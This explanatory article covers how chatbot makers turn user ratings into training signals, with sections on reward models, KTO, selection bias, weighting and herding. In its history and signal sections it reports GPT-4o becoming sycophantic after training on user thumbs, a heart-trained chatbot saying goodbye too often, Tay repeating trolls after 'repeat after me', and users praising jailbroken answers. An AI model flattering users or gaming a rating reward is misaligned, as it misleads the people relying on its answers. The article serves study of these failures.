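# User ratings as a training signal for AI models: what goes wrong and how to combine them

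## How ratings from ordinary users become a training signal

User ratings are the public's reactions to a chatbot's answers, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta log these reactions and use some of them to train later versions of the chatbot. Ratings are one kind of *user signal*, which is any recorded behaviour that a company treats as evidence of satisfaction, such as continuing the chat or returning the next day. Users' reactions are attractive as training data because users know what they wanted from the product. But few users rate answers, those who do are not typical, some coordinate their ratings, and users can like an answer that is wrong.

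A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Its makers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it on examples of the kind of answer they want (supervised fine-tuning). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the chatbot under training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what can go into the score, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. User ratings contribute to the last of these.

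### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord, likes the draft and presses thumbs-up. The company's servers store the conversation, the draft and the click, but the model doesn't change yet.

The company first cleans its logs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this over 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered the chats for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and capped each character at 3% of the conversations.

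The stored exchange then becomes a training example with the conversation so far, the answer, and a label, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, labelled answers from the Meta AI chatbot this way, using hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so nearly every 0 stands for a reader who did nothing, whether from haste, boredom or satisfaction. Their training set contained a hundred thousand hearts, which at that rate would take roughly a hundred million messages to collect.

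The company trains a second model on these examples to predict how likely users are to click on any given answer. This is a *reward model*, a model that predicts how people would judge an answer and whose scores are used to train the chatbot. The company needs one because the tenant rated only one letter, while the chatbot will write many answers during training that nobody has rated, and each needs a score. The tenant's click therefore affects the chatbot only through the reward model's predictions, and errors in those predictions affect the chatbot too.

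In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers to logged prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts probability toward the better-scoring ones. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, therefore subtracts a penalty:

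reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the model before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is zero when the answer is as likely as it was at the start, and it grows as the policy makes that answer more likely. β sets how strongly to penalise the policy for drifting from π₀.

A less aggressive way to use the same predictor is to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues had a model write several answers to a logged prompt, then added the best-scoring one to the fine-tuning examples if its score passed a threshold. They used their predictors of thumbs-up clicks and continued chats only to select data in this way. They describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

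The last step is the release, which starts with an A/B test. The company gives the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. At Meta, each group got about 10% of traffic for a week. If the new version does well, everyone gets it, people rate its answers, and the cycle starts again. Because the first round of ratings helped shape the answers rated in the second, a bias in the early data can reinforce itself.

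Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on live use and can now produce a new checkpoint, or saved version, as often as every five hours. According to a course by Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026, the signals include whether the programmer kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up, neither of which requires pressing a rating button.

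### Comparisons and single ratings

Paid annotators usually compare. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) over all recorded choices. This quantity is large when the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. Ouyang and colleagues collected many comparisons at once by having annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

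A thumbs-up has no partner. The tenant saw one letter and liked it, and no one knows what the tenant would have made of another. For data like this the usual reward model is a yes/no classifier that predicts the click:

P(click | x, y) = σ( u(x, y) )

Training minimises −[ s · log P + (1 − s) · log(1 − P) ], where s is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and P is the model's predicted probability of a click.

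The two formulas look alike, but only the Bradley-Terry formula cancels out effects shared by every answer to a prompt. It uses only the gap between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, and an easy or cheerful prompt gives no answer an advantage. With the click formula, these effects remain. A user saying a warm goodbye may leave a heart on almost any reply, while a user who has just received a justified refusal rarely will, and the classifier learns both habits along with whatever it learns about quality. Han and colleagues saw both effects. Hearts often closed a conversation on a happy note, and their predictor sometimes marked down refusals that were right.

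It is also possible to skip the reward model and train the policy on unpaired ratings directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed the best-known way of doing so. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For each rated answer the method computes ρ = log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], the same measure of drift as in the penalty above, and gives the answer a value:

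- liked answer: v = λ_D · σ( β(ρ − z₀) )
- disliked answer: v = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − ρ) )

Training raises the average v. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the policy has drifted overall, so a liked answer counts as progress only if its probability has risen by more than the general drift. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an imbalance between liked and disliked answers. With one liked answer for every ten disliked ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting the liked ones 10 to 15 times as heavily. Because σ flattens at both ends, an answer whose ρ is very far from z₀ barely changes the model. This gives some protection against mistaken clicks but risks ignoring ratings that are correct but hard to learn from.

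In their tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO (direct preference optimization), a popular method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the liked examples. These results are good evidence that training can work without pairs, but weaker evidence about thumbs from the public, because the team made the labels by splitting research collections of comparisons into a liked half and a disliked half. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to a company's situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They ran KTO in repeated rounds, each time collecting thumbs on the latest version and retraining on them, though a language model played the users.

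### Paid annotators and the public

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, two annotators agreed only about 73% of the time. One large advantage of this arrangement is that "good" has a written definition that people can read and dispute, though the definition is the company's. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to their annotators' preferences and their own, and that neither group represents everyone the model will affect.

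Annotators are also at a disadvantage because they did not write the prompts and must guess what the customer wanted. The tenant knows what they wanted and may know that the letter sounds firm, but have no idea whether it cites the right law. Annotators often lack expertise too, but an employer can tell them to check a claim, or to skip a question that is beyond them, as OpenAI did. Nobody can give the public such instructions, and each user applies their own standard, which may be accuracy, warmth, brevity or whether the answer is what they hoped to hear.

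Companies want user ratings anyway, and Williams and colleagues give three reasons: the data costs the provider nothing, satisfied users use the product more, and individual reactions might let a model adapt to individual people. Companies also like the volume, because ratings, unlike paid labels, increase with the number of users. Han and colleagues argue that guidelines capture what researchers think users want, and that this guess fails at the scale of a mass product. OpenAI claims only that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

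The argument from cost is sound as far as the label goes, although filtering and checking the clicks still takes money. The argument that users reveal needs which annotators miss is harder to establish. It would take cases where the two groups disagree and the users turn out to be right. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, at least measured the disagreement. They took messages from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, and asked three crowdworkers to judge each one:

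| What the user did | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Pressed thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| Gave no reaction | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up added little information beyond no rating at all, because crowdworkers thought most messages were fine anyway. A thumbs-down was far more informative, but crowdworkers still judged over half the messages that users called nonsensical to be good. Some of those users were probably playing around, and others may have seen a fault that an outsider reading the transcript would miss, but the numbers don't distinguish between the two groups.

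At Meta, Nie and colleagues later worked in a setting that strongly favoured user signals, with chats from millions of people and an explicit aim of raising engagement. They still made annotators' comparisons the main reward and used predictions of user behaviour as a supplement, because the behaviour data stayed noisy after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the comparisons.

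### A short history

An early cautionary example of learning from users was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Tay picked up language directly from its conversations, with no ratings, labels or reward model in between. Within a day, CNN (2016) reported, it was posting praise of Hitler. Trolls had found that it would repeat anything that followed the words "repeat after me", and Microsoft spoke of a coordinated attack.

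BlenderBot 3 followed in August 2022, on a website open to adults in the United States. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that paid crowdworkers could not supply enough data and might not share the interests of real users. They cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and they planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it live. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of the conversations as adversarial or toxic. They built a reward model from both users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and crowdworkers' labels. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the retrained model's answers good, compared with 85.3% of the original's.

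Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters, optimized directly for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on whether a user kept chatting, asked for a different reply or gave a high star rating. They left the chatbot's own weights unchanged. Instead, the chatbot drafted several replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%, though neither figure measures whether users benefited from the longer chats.

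The subject became urgent in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people who needed candour. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

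Anyone who builds such a system has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Which signals to record, and how to correct for the difference between people who rate and people who don't.
2. How to stop raters from following one another, so that a thousand ratings carry more information than the first ten.
3. How much influence to allow a coordinated group, including people who rate in order to plant a false claim or a chosen behaviour in the model.
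4. What separate standard to use in checking whether highly rated answers are good.
5. Which rule to use for combining the ratings of people who disagree. One option is *bridging*, which scores an answer by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree, and a builder who chooses it must also find a way to train a language model on the result.
6. How hard to push the policy toward the final score.
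7. Whether to release a model that users rate highly when other evidence counts against it.

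## Choosing which signals to record and correcting for who gives them

Han and colleagues wanted signals that were plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to longer-term satisfaction. No signal that a chatbot company can record does well on all three criteria. Han and colleagues admit that the choice of signal often starts from "vibes" and is checked only later.

| Signal | Volume | What it may mean |
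|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Low | Approval or complaint, with no reason |
| Heart | About 0.1% of messages on Meta AI | Approval, often of a warm tone |
| Continuing the chat | A yes or no for every answer | Interest, or an answer that needs fixing |
| Written comment | Low for praise, higher for complaints | A particular merit or fault, in words that someone must interpret |
| Asking for another answer, or editing one | Varies with the task | Dissatisfaction, curiosity or a small repair |
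| Returning in later weeks | One value per user | Satisfaction with the whole product, or habit |

Thumbs and hearts clearly show approval or disapproval, but few people give them, and those who do don't have to explain why. When Han and colleagues read messages that had received hearts, they found mostly encouraging replies, pleasant endings and factual answers that users seemed to believe. The model they trained to predict hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style.

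Recording whether the user continues the chat solves the problem of volume. Nie and colleagues counted a yes if the user wrote again within ten minutes, which gives every answer a label. But this label can favor bad answers, since a tenant who needs a letter may write back to complain about a bad one and leave once they have a good one. The signal makes more sense for Meta's AI characters, where conversation is the product. Nie and colleagues tried five signals there (continuing, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback) and kept only continuing and thumbs-up, which performed most reliably. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts for Meta's general assistant, so a builder probably has to repeat the comparison for each product.

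In a small study, Nie and colleagues also found that their predictors of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up agreed closely with their reward model trained on annotators' choices. This agreement suggests that the signals are not too noisy, but it also limits how much they can reveal about what annotators miss.

Copying an answer is another signal that requires no extra effort from the user. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, even when they like it. A copy is therefore decent evidence of approval, but the lack of one is very weak evidence of disapproval. Edits are more informative, because a user who changes two lines of a draft and keeps the rest shows which parts were wrong.

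Written comments carry the most information, and most of it disappears when a company turns each comment into a score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of one answer that is redundant but correct and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might get 0.8. They propose training the model on the comment itself. The model sees a prompt x and a comment c, and learns to write the answer y that drew the comment:

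π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

Here π₀ is the original model and p(c | x, y) is the probability that the answer receives that comment. After training, the model receives each new prompt with a favourable comment, such as "correct, efficient and compact", and writes an answer likely to receive that comment. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat training on numerical scores.

Comments from the public have been less helpful. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite answers to address real users' complaints, then tested whether training on the rewritten answers helped. It improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

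### What a returning user proves

To test the link with longer-term satisfaction, Han and colleagues looked at whether new Meta AI users were still active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of returning vary with each signal, and controlled for such things as how many prompts the person sent on the first day and how often they generated images. For each increase of ten percentage points in a person's first-day rate of giving the signal, the odds of returning changed as follows:

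| First-day signal | Odds ratio | If half of users would otherwise return |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 51.9% return |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 51.2% return |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 48.2% return |

These differences are small, even though they correspond to a change of ten percentage points in the rate of hearts, roughly a hundred times the average rate. The regression compares the few users who give many hearts with everyone else, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if ordinary users gave a new model slightly more hearts.

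The link between hearts and return visits also doesn't establish that good answers caused both. Someone excited about AI may give hearts freely and come back next week whatever the chatbot writes. The controls remove differences in how much people used the product on the first day, but not differences in temperament or need. A company can get closer to a causal answer by randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing how many return.

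Even a clean experiment would only show that one version brings more people back. The tenant whose letter worked may have no reason to open the chatbot for months, while a lonely person might come back every night and be worse off for it. Retention is also hard to use as a training label because a single yes or no a week later covers dozens of answers. Han and colleagues warn that such distant signals are much harder to predict from a model's responses. Retention is more useful for checking a whole version than for judging any one answer.

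### Four biases in the ratings of Meta's characters

In March 2026 Nie and colleagues described four biases that made their predictors of user behaviour easy to exploit.

Users often give feedback late, skipping the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and giving it to the final, concrete answer. Suppose someone asks for a travel plan and the chatbot first asks about dates and budget. The user doesn't rate the question but gives the itinerary a thumbs-up. The predictor then learns to score long answers higher than questions, even though the itinerary would have been worse without the question.

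**Ratings at farewells.** Like hearts, thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The predictor may therefore attribute a thumbs-up to a friendly "good night" when the user gave it for advice from ten minutes earlier. Nie and colleagues connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot heavily on hearts, it began saying goodbye too often.

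The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between romantic role-play and image generation. If 95% of ratings were positive in one and 60% in the other, a predictor could look accurate by identifying the activity and ignoring the answer. ChatGPT users also rate answers more highly when they ask for information or advice than when they want a task done, according to a study quoted in National Review.

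**Earlier turns.** A user who loved a poem three messages ago may give a mediocre reply a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that their predictors gave too much weight to the mood of the preceding conversation and too little to the latest answer.

Comparing scores only between answers to the same prompt cancels much of the last two biases, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't help with farewells or delayed feedback, which favour certain kinds of answer, such as flattering or long ones. Using a fixed score threshold to choose training examples reintroduces the differences between activities.

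### Who gives feedback, and about what

*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the cases someone observes differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. How serious it is depends on why some ratings are missing. If users decided at random whether to rate, there would be fewer ratings but no selection bias. If the chance of a rating depends only on things the company has recorded, such as the topic, the company can correct for it. Correction is harder when the chance depends on the missing opinion itself, for example because angry users are more likely to rate than contented ones. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*.

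*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that thumbs are missing in this last way. It cites a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of answers were good. The 83% comes from a statistical correction that Morandi published with another colleague, so the example mainly shows how far a correction can move the number.

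Researchers outside AI companies rarely see thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but they can look for praise and complaints in users' next messages. Their main source is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found feedback in 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447.

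Liu and colleagues found a much higher rate when they marked 34 WildChat conversations by hand, with feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in nearly all the later ones. Their rate is higher partly because they counted every rephrased request and every request for missing detail as negative feedback. Automatic labelling may explain more of the gap, since a language model they tested on the same conversations found only 36% of the feedback. There's therefore no agreed figure for how often users give feedback in words, although all three teams found more complaints than praise.

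The direction of the bias depends on how users give feedback. A heart button can only record approval, while typed feedback comes mostly from people who want something fixed. Morandi and Viswanathan report that surveys of software products, online shops and helpdesks also find 1.5 to 6 times as much negative feedback as positive.

Praise can also mean different things on different platforms. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people test chatbots. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better written than average, which fits the idea that users thank a chatbot for handling a hard request well. On the testing site, they were the worst written. Many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly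 more toxic than randomly chosen ones.

A small number of complaints about correct refusals can also do a lot of harm. Peng and colleagues built a training set of 186,000 rated exchanges from WildChat and found only 572 in which a user had complained about a correct refusal. They relabelled those and trained a reward model. On test questions where refusing was right, the model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the relabelling. But relabelling made the results worse on harmless questions, where the model scored the helpful answer higher 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% without it. Han and colleagues tried filtering similar cases out of their heart data, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead.

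Peng and colleagues also built pairs of equal-sized training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on data from more users did consistently better, which is a good reason to cap how many ratings any one person contributes.

### Correcting for unequal rating rates

Suppose a chatbot handles a million messages. Task users, who want letters and spreadsheets, send 90% of them and rate 0.1% of the answers they get. Companionship users send the other 10% and rate 2% of their answers.

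| | Task users | Companionship users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Ratings | 900 | 2,000 |
| Share of ratings | 31% | 69% |
| Share positive | 60% | 90% |

Users who send 10% of the messages give 69% of the ratings. The unweighted average rating is 81% positive, but the users who send the other 90% of messages are much less satisfied.

The standard remedy is *inverse-probability weighting*. Each rating gets a weight equal to one divided by the chance that an answer in its group gets a rating:

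estimate = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / P(rated | group of i)

Here s is 1 for a positive rating and 0 for a negative one. A task user's rating gets a weight of 1,000, because it stands for 1,000 answers, and a companionship user's rating gets 50. The weights add up to 900,000 for task users and 100,000 for companionship users, which matches the traffic. The corrected estimate is 63%. To train a reward model on the corrected data, the builder multiplies each rated example's training loss by the weight of its rating.

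Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. With these weights, the 2,900 ratings carry only as much information as about 1,100 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw², and the standard error doubles from 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. In training, one mistaken or dishonest click by a task user counts as much as 20 clicks by companionship users. Builders often cap the weights for this reason. A cap of 200 would raise the effective number of ratings to about 1,900, but it would also move the estimate back up to 71%. Finer groups make this tradeoff worse, since some will have only a few ratings and very large weights.

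A cruder method is to choose examples so that their mix resembles the traffic. Nie and colleagues sampled training conversations this way, matching region, language, purpose and length either to real traffic or to a target they had set. They also made sure that at least 10% of the examples were first exchanges, because first impressions strongly affect whether people stay.

### When the answer affects who rates it

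The weights above assume that, within a group, happy and unhappy users are equally likely to rate. Suppose instead that task users are happy with 80% of their answers, and rate 0.075% of the answers they like and 0.2% of the ones they dislike. Then 720,000 good answers produce 540 positive ratings and 180,000 bad answers produce 360 negative ones, for a total of 900 ratings, 60% of them positive, as before. The weighted estimate is still 63%, but the truth is now 81% (if companionship users' ratings are representative). The plain average happens to match the truth in this case, so the correction has made the estimate worse.

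More ratings wouldn't help. Within each group the company observes two things, the number of ratings and the share that are positive, and it needs to know three: the share of good answers and the rating rates of happy and unhappy users. If p is the positive share of ratings and κ is how many times likelier an unhappy user is to rate, the true share of good answers is

q = pκ / (1 − p + pκ)

If p is 60%, then q is 60% when κ is 1, 80% when κ is 2.67, and 90% when κ is 6. So q depends heavily on κ, which the ratings don't contain.

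Morandi and Viswanathan measured the resulting error in a simulation. They took about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, sorted them into 18 topics, and generated artificial ratings. About 62% of the answers counted as good. Each topic had its own basic rating rate and its own κ, drawn from a range between 1 and a maximum. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

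| Maximum κ | Plain average | Inverse-probability weights | Model with assumed rating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting is almost perfect when only the topic affects who rates, but it fails badly once answer quality affects who rates. The last column shows the paper's own method, which fills in the missing information with an assumption. The starting assumption is that happy users rate about 7% of the time and unhappy ones about 2.5 times as often, with a wide margin around both. Over 50 simulated runs, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value, but a typical interval was 40 percentage points wide. The method also had far more data than most companies have, since about 17% of answers got a rating in the main run.

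The assumption about rating rates is the weak point. A company can count its thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but it can't work out κ from those counts without some idea of how many answers are good. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half are, and argue that their margins cover anything from 30% to 70%. But in the deployed system they cite, an estimated 83% of answers were good. If a system gets two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, κ is 2 when half the answers are good and almost 10 when 83% are. Checking how well a model fits the ratings isn't a reliable test of the assumption either, because in the simulation a model that missed the truth by 26 points fitted the observed ratings almost as well as one that missed by 8.

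Copying raises the same difficulty for training labels. Wang and colleagues assume that a user copies an answer when they both like it, with probability L, and are inclined to copy that kind of answer, with probability A. The probability that the user liked an answer they didn't copy is then L(1 − A) / (1 − LA). If L is 50%, this is 17% for a factual answer that people usually copy (A = 80%) and 49% for small talk that they rarely copy (A = 5%). Their method trains one predictor for L and another for A, then labels each uncopied answer with the resulting probability instead of marking them all "disliked".

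This is a clear improvement on treating silence as dislike, and Wang and colleagues report more accurate reward models on three public datasets with simulated copying. But we can only estimate the product of L and A from the logs. If people seldom copy a certain kind of answer, they may dislike it or have no use for a copy. The proof that the method is unbiased holds only if the estimated probabilities are correct.

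The most dependable way to deal with this bias is to collect some judgments that don't depend on who chose to react. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the corrected estimate against a small set of answers that people have judged for quality. If a company draws 400 answers at random from all its traffic, rated or not, and pays people to judge every one, it can estimate the share of good answers to within about five percentage points, however biased its user ratings are. The judges will apply their own standard, which may differ from the users'. The company could instead ask a random sample of users, but some won't respond, and they may again be the contented ones.

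## Keeping ratings independent of one another

Unequal weights reduce how much a company can learn from a set of ratings, and correlated errors can reduce it much further. An error is the gap between what a user clicked and what the answer deserved. If one user presses thumbs-down because of a bad day and another presses thumbs-up by accident, their errors are unrelated, and such errors mostly cancel in a large average. But if a thousand users press thumbs-up because they saw that others had, their errors all point the same way, and averaging doesn't remove them.

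For n ratings whose errors each have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of the average is

variance = (σ² / n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Dividing n by the term in square brackets gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent ratings that would produce an equally precise average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 ratings and a correlation ρ of 0.01 between raters, n_eff is 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99. A correlation that small would be hard to notice between two raters, but if 60% of the ratings are positive, it raises the standard error of that percentage from 0.5 to 4.9 percentage points. Collecting more ratings barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

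Raters should of course agree when an answer is good. The ρ in the formula covers only the mistakes they share.

### How a cascade starts

Errors can become correlated through *herding*, where raters follow the ratings of others, and this can happen even when the raters reason sensibly. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the hints favour B. The one person with a hint for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person has a hint for B but can tell from the first person's choice that the first hint favoured A. The two hints cancel out, so she goes to A because of the 51%. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces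 the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined hints make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave this process its name and calculated how often it goes wrong. Suppose visitors to a website try a new chatbot character and decide, one after another, whether to recommend it. Each forms an impression that is right with probability p and sees what earlier visitors decided, but not why. Their model then works like this:

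1. The first visitor follows their own impression.
2. The second does the same if the two agree. If the first visitor recommended the character and the second has a bad impression, the evidence is balanced and the second tosses a coin.
3. If both recommended it, the third recommends it too, even with a bad impression. The first recommendation cancels that impression and the second tips the balance.
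4. The fourth knows that the third would have recommended it regardless, so has no more to go on than the third did, and also recommends it. So does everyone after that.

If the first two visitors disagree, the third starts afresh. The same steps can lead everyone to reject a good character.

When each visitor's impression is right 70% of the time, the formula gives about a 25% chance of ending in the wrong cascade, however many people follow. If 101 such visitors voted without seeing one another's votes, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. Even if impressions are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is under 0.1%.

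A little public evidence can overturn a cascade, because thousands of recommendations may be based on only two people's impressions. If visitors could see earlier impressions as well as decisions, a long run of bad impressions would eventually reverse the cascade. This is a reason to prefer written comments to bare counts when a site must show earlier feedback.

Models of herding describe people who gain by choosing correctly. A user who has already read an answer gains little by deferring to strangers' opinions of it, so these models can't establish that users follow earlier ratings.

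### Experiments with songs and comments

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, who chose songs to play, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight copies of the market, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same copy had downloaded each song.

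The eight charts differed more than chance could explain. Every song started with zero downloads in every copy, so the charts would have been nearly the same if quality alone determined success. Excellent songs seldom did badly and terrible ones seldom did well, but a song in between could finish almost anywhere. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few hits in all eight copies than among participants who saw no counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid.

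Participants downloaded only songs they had chosen to play, so the counts may have worked partly by directing attention. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect on ratings themselves, using a news site similar to Reddit where users vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they gave some new comments a false upvote, others a false downvote and left the rest alone. MIT News reported that the sample contained 101,281 comments. According to Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian site about the press, 4,049 got a false upvote and 1,942 a false downvote.

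A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and it raised final scores by 25% on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and these cancelled out, leaving no lasting effect. False upvotes led to more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

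After a false vote, the same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes than before, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence that the false vote worked by bringing out a different kind of voter.

In a larger experiment on Reddit, users did not reliably correct unfair downvotes. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used a program to cast random votes on new posts and comments and checked the scores four days later.

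| First vote | Effect on posts' final scores | Effect on comments' final scores |
|---|---|---|
| False upvote | +11% | No significant rise in the average |
| False downvote | −5% | −37% |

The difference is probably due to how the two sites ordered their content. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where people could see it and correct the score. Reddit sorts by votes and by default shows only the top 200 comments, so one early downvote can hide a comment from people who might have upvoted it. The layout a company chooses for such a site therefore affects how much herding occurs.

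Herding can also fade. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites van de Rijt's 2022 reanalysis of the music data, which found that popularity moved closer to quality as downloads accumulated. This is somewhat reassuring for a song with hundreds of downloads, but less so for an item that will only ever get a few dozen ratings.

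### Where herding can enter chatbot feedback

Most thumbs on chatbot answers are private. The tenant who liked a letter saw no count, and nobody else will rate that letter, so the herding in these experiments can't occur inside an ordinary chat. But ratings can become correlated in other ways:

| Route | Documented | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Votes scraped from forums | Earlier votes, author reputation and position influence votes | How much of this a reward model learns |
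| Like counts on shared characters and outputs | Counts influence choices of songs and votes on comments | That they do the same for chatbot outputs |
| A model's brand | Authors' badges influence votes on their answers | That a model's name influences ratings |
| Public campaigns | Groups organise votes on social sites | That online complaints shift private thumbs |
| AI judges that see counts | Language models herd when recommending songs | That they do so when scoring answers for training |
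| Annotators' working conditions | Strain among content moderators | That strain changes preference labels |

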